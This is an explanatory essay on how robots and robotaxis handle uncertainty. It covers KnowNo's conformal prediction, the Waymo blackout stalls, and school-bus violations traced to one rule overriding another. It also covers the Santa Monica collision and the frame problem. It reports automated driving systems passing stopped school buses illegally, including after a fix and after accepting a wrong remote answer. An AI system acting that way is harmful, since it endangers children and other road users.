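Suppose there are nine calibration cases, with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.80, and the user accepts a failure rate of 20%. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth smallest score is 0.62, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.38. For the microwave instruction, the model might give 0.48 to the plastic bowl, 0.41 to the metal bowl and 0.11 to the other three options together. Both bowls are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the instruction is "bring me a Coke" and the model gives 0.90 to picking up the Coke, no other option can reach 0.38, so the robot fetches the Coke without asking.

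If a user accepts a failure rate of only 10%, k is 9 and the cut-off is 0.20, so the robot will ask more often. At 5%, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time. A failure rate of 5% requires at least 19 calibration cases.

### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

where y is the correct option in the new case. The reason is a simple argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct option at least 80% of the time.

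This argument doesn't require the model's confidences to be accurate. A worse model produces larger sets and more questions, but the success rate holds. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B. Its plans were still correct in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the researchers' main model, PaLM-2L.

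The basic guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so a robot calibrated on one particular set may fail more often than the target rate. The researchers therefore used 400 cases and calibrated to a lower failure rate than the user's target, chosen so that 99% of such calibration sets would meet that target. For a target of 15%, this means calibrating at about 11%. Labelling the 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

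Errors add up over longer tasks, and each action changes the situation the robot faces next. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, completes five steps without error only 59% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores a whole sequence by the step where the model assigned the lowest confidence to the correct action. It applies the resulting threshold at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

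The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Ren and colleagues suggest that a future robot could collect these in its user's home. Even then, the guarantee would hold only on average, as with the standard method on icy roads. A robot could meet an 85% target and still fail often on the few instructions that involve a danger such as the metal bowl.

### How well it worked, and how often it asked

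In the kitchen experiment, a mobile robot fetched objects, put them in drawers or threw them away. With KnowNo and a target of 85%, it chose a correct plan in 87% of cases, compared with 62% when it always followed the model's first choice. In a second experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes but had only a partial list of them. The target was 75%, and the arm reached 76% with help and 41% without.

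The kitchen robot needed help in 67% of cases and the sorting arm in 92% of trials, partly because the researchers had deliberately made many instructions ambiguous. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their combined confidence passes a set level, the robots needed help in 81% of kitchen cases and every sorting trial to reach the same share of correct plans.

The kitchen robot sometimes failed even with a correct plan. It finished only 76% of its tasks because its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover failed movements or perception errors. In the sorting experiment, the object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, and the researchers avoided putting such items on the table together. If a detector reported one bowl where there were two, the language model would not detect the ambiguity.

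KnowNo controls how often the robot is right, but this does not ensure that it recognises an ambiguous instruction. In one kitchen trial, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers below. KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, which Ren and colleagues attribute to a bias in the model towards top drawers. The trial counts as a success because the person happened to want that option, although a human in the robot's place would probably have asked.

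Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions robots ask. *CoFineLLM* (2025) further trains the language model to keep the final sets small, and reports smaller sets and less need for help than the methods it was compared with. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) replaces the fixed score with a small network that takes in geometry and the kinds of object present. The method is meant to be more cautious where the danger is greater and less cautious elsewhere. It runs on a computer that draws less than 30 watts.

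*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies KnowNo's threshold to a vision-language model that checks a robot's candidate actions against descriptions of their predicted results. Its title includes a third option, learning, for when neither acting nor asking is enough. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), lists work that distinguishes ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. This distinction is useful because a person can easily say which bowl they meant, but may be no better than the robot at working out how to grip it.

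### The blackout of 20 December 2025

KnowNo's guarantee does not cover how long the person takes to answer. A robot arm at a table can wait without harm, but a car usually has to wait in the road, where a delay can be dangerous.

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases the software also requests confirmation from remote assistance, and the car waits in place for a reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days after the outage, the company set up these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution".

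According to a filing by Waymo (2026) with the California Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal and replies slowed down. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall its cars.

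Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, which is at least two minutes during which the car can't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. Many cars stopped more than once, so some accounts were wrong to report 1,500 stalled cars.

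At a conference before the commission on 9 January, Waymo's representative said stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority later reported at least three cases. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The head of the emergency department told a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that city staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to clear the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

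Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate here because the software's rule for requesting confirmation created the workload that managers had not planned for.

### Why one robot's guarantee does not protect a fleet

Suppose that 800 cars are on the road and that each has a 1% chance of sending a request in any given minute. Together they send 8 a minute on average. Suppose also that 15 agents are free to answer and that each request takes one of them 45 seconds. With c agents and s minutes per request, the team can handle

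c / s = 15 / 0.75 = 20 requests a minute

If the cars become unsure independently of one another, the number of requests per minute usually stays close to 8. It exceeds 20 in only about one minute in 10,000, and the backlog then clears almost immediately.

In a blackout the cars' doubts have a common cause. Suppose that each car's chance of sending a request rises to 3.75% a minute. That is still only one request every 27 minutes, which would seem reasonable to anyone watching a single car. But the fleet now sends λ = 30 requests a minute, and at first the backlog grows by

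λ − c / s = 30 − 20 = 10 cars a minute

Within about five minutes, 40 cars are waiting, and the latest to join them will wait about two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage in California. The backlog then grows more slowly because waiting cars send no new requests. It levels off when about 270 of the 800 cars are standing still, each for about 13 minutes.

These figures are invented. Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent that evening or how many agents were answering them. It had told the Senate that exchanges with its agents "typically last only seconds", according to The Verge. Short exchanges let each agent answer more requests, but the queue still grows when requests arrive faster than the agents can answer them.

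A conformal guarantee could hold throughout such an evening. It concerns the share of cases in which the correct action is in the set, averaged over cases like those used for calibration. It doesn't limit how many robots ask at once or stop them from making the same mistake together. If 800 cars with the same software meet the same unusual signal, a 5% failure rate may mean that about 40 fail each time, or that all 800 fail one time in 20. And if the calibration data contained few blackouts, even the average may not hold during one.

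Asking a human is also less useful when the queue is long. SIGMA, a system designed by Chen and colleagues, consults a larger model only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for the delay. If a confirmation is worth 5 units to a car and each second of waiting subtracts 0.1, a ten-second wait is worthwhile, but a 13-minute wait, which subtracts 78 units, is not. A car that assumes the normal delay when the queue is long will keep asking when it should cross the junction by its own rule or get out of the traffic.

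Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answer requests in the order they arrive may then help a car that can't move until another one does. He speculates that the industry as a whole has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many.

Smith also questions how such cars are classified. Under SAE J3016, a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, or stable stop, without human help. He says a car that pauses in a busy lane to wait for advice, where a human driver wouldn't pause, arguably belongs in Level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

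### What Waymo changed after the blackout

Waymo's filing describes two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces their requests. At the March hearing, a Waymo product director said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a dark signal, as quoted by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

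In the queueing example, halving the requests to 15 a minute would prevent a lasting backlog with the same 15 agents. Handling all 30 would take at least 23 agents. Reducing the number of questions is a sensible repair, but it also removes a safety check. Whether that matters depends on how often an agent's reply had stopped a car from making a mistake, which Waymo hasn't published. If agents almost always confirmed the car's plan, the check mostly added delay.

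The second change covers only dark traffic signals, and only after Waymo has marked the region. Other events, such as a storm that floods many streets, could still make many cars unsure at once.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, based partly on video.

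The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses.

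Asking a person was reasonable, because someone looking at the scene can use the children at the kerb, the time of day and the position of the bus to work out what is happening, even if the lights are hard to see. This situation recognition is the main thing a human can add to a list of detected objects.

A yes-or-no exchange could convey little of that. The question also combined two others, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "No" could be an answer to either. The agent's answer included no reason or degree of certainty, and the NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No."

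The exchange turned a safe state into an unsafe one. Before the reply, the car was doing what the law required. Suppose its software put the probability of active signals at 90%, and that agents wrongly say "No" to active signals 2% of the time and correctly say "No" to inactive ones 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability of active signals is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

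If the harms have the same 1,000-to-1 ratio as in the Cruise example, the car should move only when the probability is below about 0.1%. So even a "No" from a very reliable agent would not justify driving on. The car could have waited for the stop arms to fold in, or asked a second agent. Waymo hasn't said how its software weighed the agent's reply against what its cameras showed.

KnowNo has the same weakness. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantee requires the person to give correct help. If helpers in the kitchen experiment had chosen wrongly 5% of the time, the share of correct plans could have fallen from 87% to about 84%. That loss is small because the average includes many harmless errors, such as fetching the wrong drink, whereas a single error at a school bus can kill a child.

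Five of the human drivers in Austin passed the bus illegally, so a system that copied the traffic around it would have done the same. The fixed rule was safer than relying on the agent or copying the other drivers.

### How far robotaxis depend on remote staff

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the remote operators who help their self-driving cars. All seven refused to disclose how often the operators help, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of a fleet's performance is due to its software, or how close its operators are to being overloaded on an ordinary day.

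The little evidence from insiders is old. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a former Waymo operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements (occasions when the driving system was switched off) over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The letter describes the discrepancy as unexplained, but the two numbers may measure different things.

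Waymo replied in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. They respond to requests, and the driving system can use or reject their advice. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 11,760 agent hours a week, or less than two minutes available per ride, so the agents can't be doing most of the driving. This average doesn't show whether 70 agents are enough at the busiest moment.

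Waymo describes its remote assistance as advice only. The one exception is its US-based Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and other incidents and could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told Markey that its operators can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph.

Delay matters much more for remote driving than for giving advice remotely. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph a car covers 1.3 metres in that time, before the operator has begun to react. Tesla gave the senator no figures for its lag. Waymo reported a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Delays that short make little difference when a stationary car asks a question.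 In San Francisco the cars waited minutes because nobody was free to answer.

The inquiry also drew attention to where the agents work. About half of Waymo's were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Those in the Philippines need a driving licence from that country but not an American one. Markey's report treats this as a safety risk, and knowledge of local traffic law does matter when an agent is judging a school bus. But the Austin incident, which the report uses to raise questions about licences and delay, is weak evidence on both. The agent was in Michigan, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove on, so an image a fraction of a second old is unlikely to explain the agent's answer.

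All seven companies also told Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Austin is stronger evidence against this claim, because Waymo's system accepted some there. A car that could always recognise a wrong answer would rarely need to ask a human. But a car can still refuse to act on a reply that conflicts with something it detects clearly, such as an extended stop arm.

In March 2026 Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' use of remote operators, and he announced that he was preparing a bill with reporting requirements and standards for the operators' location, qualifications and connection delays (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). After the blackout Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, had also called for regulation of remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness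 During Crises* (2025). Waymo opposes a fixed limit on how long its staff can take to answer passengers, which is a related service. It argues in its filing that staffing needs will change as the fleet grows and the cars learn to handle more situations without people.

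## Robotaxis around school buses and schoolchildren

The remote agent's wrong answer accounts for one illegal pass of a school bus in Austin. Waymo's cars had passed stopped buses there many times before, and the company traced some of these cases to its software. Two sensible rules conflicted, and the cars followed the wrong one. Waymo corrected the order of the rules in November 2025, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, while driving well below the speed limit.

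### How one rule overrode another

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the full length of its left side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation after a television station aired video of the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may cross the road from behind the bus.

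Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. Its cars were designed to stop for a school bus and stay stopped until the bus's lights went off and its arm folded in. They were also designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which for Waymo include public buses and school buses. Both features existed before the fault. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September.

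After that, a car could detect a school bus, stop or begin to stop, and then predict that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule about priority vehicles required it to clear the way, so it drove on while the stop arm was still out. The filing describes this fault only in cars that had already detected the bus and were stopped or stopping, so better detection would not have prevented it.

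A simple model shows how a rule can cause trouble without anyone editing it. Imagine that a car moves out of the way whenever it puts the probability that it is blocking a priority vehicle above 50%. If the old predictor gives 5% beside a loading school bus, the rule never applies there and nobody notices that it conflicts with the rule to stay. If a new predictor gives 60% in some of these scenes, the car drives on. Waymo has not published how its software represents the two rules, but the remedy it describes amounts to a fixed order:

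1. If a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, stay.
2. Otherwise, if the car is blocking a priority vehicle, move.

A person would hardly see a conflict, since a bus that is letting children off isn't about to drive away. With the new order, the wrong prediction does no harm beside a school bus, but the robotaxi may still make it. The rules can also truly conflict, for example if an ambulance comes up behind a car that has stopped for a bus. A human driver might pull to the side without passing the bus, an option that neither rule includes.

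Checking every possible conflict between rules in advance is difficult. A system with 50 rules has 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 / 2), and a change to a predictor that all the rules use can affect any of them. Tests also have to continue after the car stops for the bus. The fault in the August software appeared only after the stop, so a test that ended there would have missed it. Waymo hasn't said what its tests covered.

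### The fix and the passes that followed

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident. Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, but NHTSA describes one that stopped, so these may be different cars. In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in the number of passes. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 November and finished on 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November, to the fault and knew of no collisions.

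This fault probably doesn't explain all the passes. Waymo's engineers were looking into an increase, which implies that some passes had happened before. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six passes in Atlanta since May, three months before the software changed. In Austin, the school district had counted 19 passes by 20 November, seven more than the number of citations Waymo linked to the fault across all cities. The district's transport director said the cars treated a bus like a stop sign and that some didn't stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Stopping and then going fits the conflict between the rules, but failing to stop at all fits it less well.

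Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district replied that five of the 19 violations had happened since that letter. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because installation began only on 5 November and the cars involved may not have had the new software yet.

The later cases are stronger evidence. Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. The NTSB mentions another on 14 January. On 19 December, a Waymo slowed but did not stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it to reach a bus, according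 to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

The district had put the earlier rate at 1.5 violations a week. Allowing for holidays, there were about five school weeks between 18 November and 14 January, so the old rate would have produced about eight violations. Austin recorded at least six. If the rate hadn't changed, six or fewer violations would still occur about a third of the time. Waymo spoke of "material improvement" in this period, but Austin's figures are too small to confirm or refute that.

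Reordering the rules can't help if the car doesn't recognise that the bus's signals are on, and on 12 January the car in Austin was unsure whether they were. Waymo seems to have suspected such a problem, since it told reporters that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a car park for four hours of tests with two Waymo cars.

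### The request to stand down

On 20 November the Austin school district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to. The district said that Waymo refused its demand.

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported a claim by Waymo's chief safety officer that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. If he was right, a stand-down might have done harm by leaving some passengers with worse drivers. The claim is hard to check. An Austin police official said that the district had issued over 7,000 violations to drivers of all kinds and 24 to Waymo, which makes Waymo's share about 1 in 290. Its cars were better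 than the average driver only if they made up more than 1 in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

Waymo has not published how often its cars illegally pass the stopped school buses they encounter. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than people, which would mean an illegal pass in about 1 in 2,900 encounters. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. With both, the agency could calculate a failure rate for each version.

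The police official also said that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with them is a little unfair, because a fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does. But unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a correction after the first ticket should reach every one of them.

While its engineers worked on the software, Waymo could also have limited the danger without stopping service entirely. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using online services that track school buses to help the cars avoid them, but as far as he knows, Waymo did neither.

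### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the query document, reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential and publicly listed only eight citations from Austin.

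The finding that most incidents happened after the fix is surprising given the public figures. Austin and Atlanta together reported about 25 passes up to 20 November 2025, and Austin reported about six more by mid-January. NHTSA must either know of many later passes that never became public or have left out many of the earlier ones. The rate didn't necessarily rise, though, because the faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period after the fix may cover most of a year.

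The recall covered 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the query covers 2,895. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) describes the 2,895 as all the affected vehicles that Waymo had updated by 17 November 2025, but the recall report describes the 3,067 the same way. Waymo may have retired 172 cars or corrected its count, but neither the company nor NHTSA appears to have explained the difference.

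Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is compatible with NHTSA's finding if the later incidents were concentrated in the winter. The lack of citations would also be good evidence that Waymo had fixed the problem, at least in Austin, where all 519 of the district's buses have cameras. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query, excluding the summer holidays. If the cars had still been receiving more than one citation every seven weeks on average, the chance of none in 20 weeks would have been less than 5%.

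No one outside the company has confirmed the claim, which concerns citations rather than how often its cars pass school buses. Elsewhere, a pass may leave no record. Koopman notes that the reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a car pass a bus.

### The child in Santa Monica

In the recall report, Waymo argued that a car passing a school bus could still detect and avoid people because all its sensors were working. That is true of a child in plain view, but the sensors can't detect a child hidden behind a bus. The law protects children who step out from behind a vehicle too late for anyone to react.

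At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica turned left into 24th Street. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner after she had crossed most of its width. It stopped almost at once. The girl fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and a remote agent called the emergency services.

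This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that draws on video from the school and the car. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), written five days after the crash, states that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

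The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, a distance the car would cover in just over a second and a half at 17 mph. The car may still have been speeding up after its turn, but the NTSB's account doesn't cover that.

Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched the girl. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This is plausible, because if both brake at 7 m/s², the human would only have to start braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the car's quick reaction may well have spared the girl a worse injury.

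But the model starts the human driver at the same speed as the robotaxi, so it compares their reactions and doesn't account for the possibility that a cautious human might already have been driving more slowly. A driver who sees parents' cars queuing outside a school at half past eight expects a door to open or a child to run out, and many would slow down even without a sign. A parent in Austin told FOX 7 that people look both ways in a school zone because they know children could be around. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby.

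Waymo's own figures show how much a slightly lower speed would have mattered. For a car that brakes steadily,

impact speed² = starting speed² − 2 × braking rate × braking distance

With speeds in miles per hour, the last term was 17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253. A car that began braking at the same place from any speed below √253, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped before reaching the girl. The Waymo would not have hit her at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. A slower car also travels less far before it starts to brake, which adds to the margin. A person who took a full second to respond could have stopped in time only if driving no faster than about 13 mph.

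The Waymo probably did worse than a careful human driver would have, but many drivers wouldn't have been that careful. It was going 8 mph below the 25 mph limit. A person driving at the limit with a one-second reaction time would have hit the girl before the brakes took effect, so the car probably did better than a driver who merely kept to the limit.

Engineers can easily program a car to slow down on mapped streets around schools at the start and end of the day, but making it cautious wherever a child might be hidden is much harder. A child running at 3 metres per second covers the metre and a half between a parked car and the traffic in half a second, barely enough time for a car to begin braking. A system that guarded against this everywhere would have to drive very slowly past every parked vehicle in the city. People are cautious mainly where a child is likely to appear, which they judge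 from cues that speed limits don't reflect, such as a queue of family cars or an ice-cream van. Engineers can write a rule for each cue, but they can never list every cue, which is an example of the qualification problem.

### Waymo's crash record

When journalists asked about the school buses, Waymo repeatedly pointed to its overall safety record. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the company claimed in December 2025 that it had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. It also claimed a fivefold reduction in injury crashes of all kinds. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that the figure for serious injuries had risen to 95% by November 2026. That number is less well supported than the 91%, because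 Head Topics is a news aggregator and its article gets the remote agent's answer in Austin wrong.

Such figures compare two rates:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes / Waymo's miles) / (human drivers' crashes / human drivers' miles)

A reduction of 92% means that Waymo's cars have 8% as many such crashes per mile as human drivers, hence its phrase "twelve times fewer". Increasing the reduction from 91% to 95% would nearly halve the remaining crashes, from 9% of the human rate to 5%.

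Waymo calculated these percentages itself. NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. The size of the advantage depends on which human crash rate Waymo uses for comparison, because city streets have more crashes per mile than motorways, and people don't report all their minor crashes. The record is also too short to show much about deaths. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were then adding about two million a week. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are could have driven that far without one.

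The miles also come from many versions of the software. Koopman argues that if the school bus problem was new in autumn 2025, the earlier safe miles were driven by a different system and didn't predict how the new one would behave around buses. The recall report supports his argument, since it traces the fault to a single release. The earlier record is still useful because most of the software's behaviour carries over from one version to the next, but it can't show that the latest release has no new faults.

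### A good average and a recurring fault

A robotaxi fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a serious weakness in one situation. For example, human drivers might injure 100 pedestrians over some distance, one of them at a school bus. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet might cause 92% fewer injuries everywhere else, or about 8, but be ten times as dangerous at school buses and injure 10 children there. Its total of 18 would still be 82% lower than the human drivers' total, so nobody could detect the problem from the total alone.

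Waymo's cars hit no one in about 30 publicly reported passes of school buses, but that record alone can't rule out a collision rate as high as 10% per pass. The rate is surely much lower, but we know that only because human drivers in Austin pass thousands of buses a year and seldom hit a child.

A reader of Koopman's article objected that almost everyone commits ten or more traffic violations a day, and asked whether a few rare weaknesses aren't worth accepting if many fewer people die overall. This is a good argument against banning robotaxis, because replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers would lead to more injuries if Waymo's figures are even roughly right. It is a weaker argument for operating the cars as usual despite a known fault, because Waymo could have kept them away from school buses for a few hours a day and retained nearly all of the benefit.

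Koopman observes that a person who broke the school bus law dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, while Waymo faced no visible penalty from state regulators. He proposes something like the points system for human drivers, under which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to suspend service or exclude the situation where they occur from its operational design domain. Regulators would then respond to a specific fault even if the company's average safety record was good.

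## Attempts to write common sense down as logic

Since the 1950s, some researchers have written general facts about the world in logic so that a machine can deduce what to do in situations nobody described in advance. This is meant to avoid writing a separate rule for every cue, such as a queue of family cars outside a school. The work solved a well-defined technical problem about how actions change the world. It has been much less successful at supplying all the facts a person would use, or at picking out the few that matter at a given moment.

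### A program that takes advice

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed a program called the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (1960). People would improve its behaviour by telling it facts, without needing to know how it worked inside. By his definition, a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what people tell it and what it already knows. He had presented the idea in England in November 1958, according to a progress report he wrote with Minsky.

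McCarthy's example was getting from a desk at home to the airport. The program has facts such as at(I, desk), at(car, home) and at(airport, county), and rules such as that a person can walk between any two places in a walkable area. From 16 such premises, it deduces that it should first walk to the car. He deliberately left out the fact that one can drive from his home to the airport. A county with n places would need n(n − 1)/2 such facts, or 499,500 for 1,000 places. Nobody remembers them one by one, and a few general rules cover them all.

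In the discussion after the talk, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the idea half-baked. He said that a taxi might be cheaper and that the argument left out the flight's departure time. He mainly asked how a machine storing millions of facts would pick out the ones it needed. McCarthy replied that his small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity. Later work supports Bar-Hillel's doubt about finding the relevant facts more than it supports McCarthy's optimism.

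### One action in symbols

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out the situation calculus, a logical notation for actions and their effects. A situation is the complete state of the world at one instant. A fluent is anything that can differ between situations, such as which floor a robot is on. The notation do(a, s) means the situation that results from doing action a in situation s.

For a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, a rule about taking the lift to floor f could be

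LiftWorks(s) → RobotOn(f, do(ride(f), s))

In words, if the lift works in situation s, then the robot is on floor f after riding to it. Suppose the robot rides to the third floor while an office door is closed. The rule implies that the robot is now on the third floor, but it implies nothing about whether the door is still closed, so it is consistent with the ride having opened the door.

To rule that out, the designer has to add a statement called a frame axiom:

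DoorOpen(do(ride(f), s)) ↔ DoorOpen(s)

This means that the door is open after the ride if and only if it was open before. The table shows how many such statements are needed for a small example with four actions and five fluents.

| Action | Robot's floor | Parcel's floor | Robot holds parcel | Door open | Light on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride the lift | Changes | Changes if held | Same | Same | Same |
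| Pick up the parcel | Same | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Put down the parcel | Same | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Open the door | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Same |

Fifteen of the 20 combinations need a frame axiom. A sixteenth is needed to state that the parcel stays on its floor if the robot rides without it. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents there are 100,000 combinations, and if each action changes five fluents, 99,500 of them are non-effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* defines the technical problem as describing what actions do without writing out these obvious non-effects.

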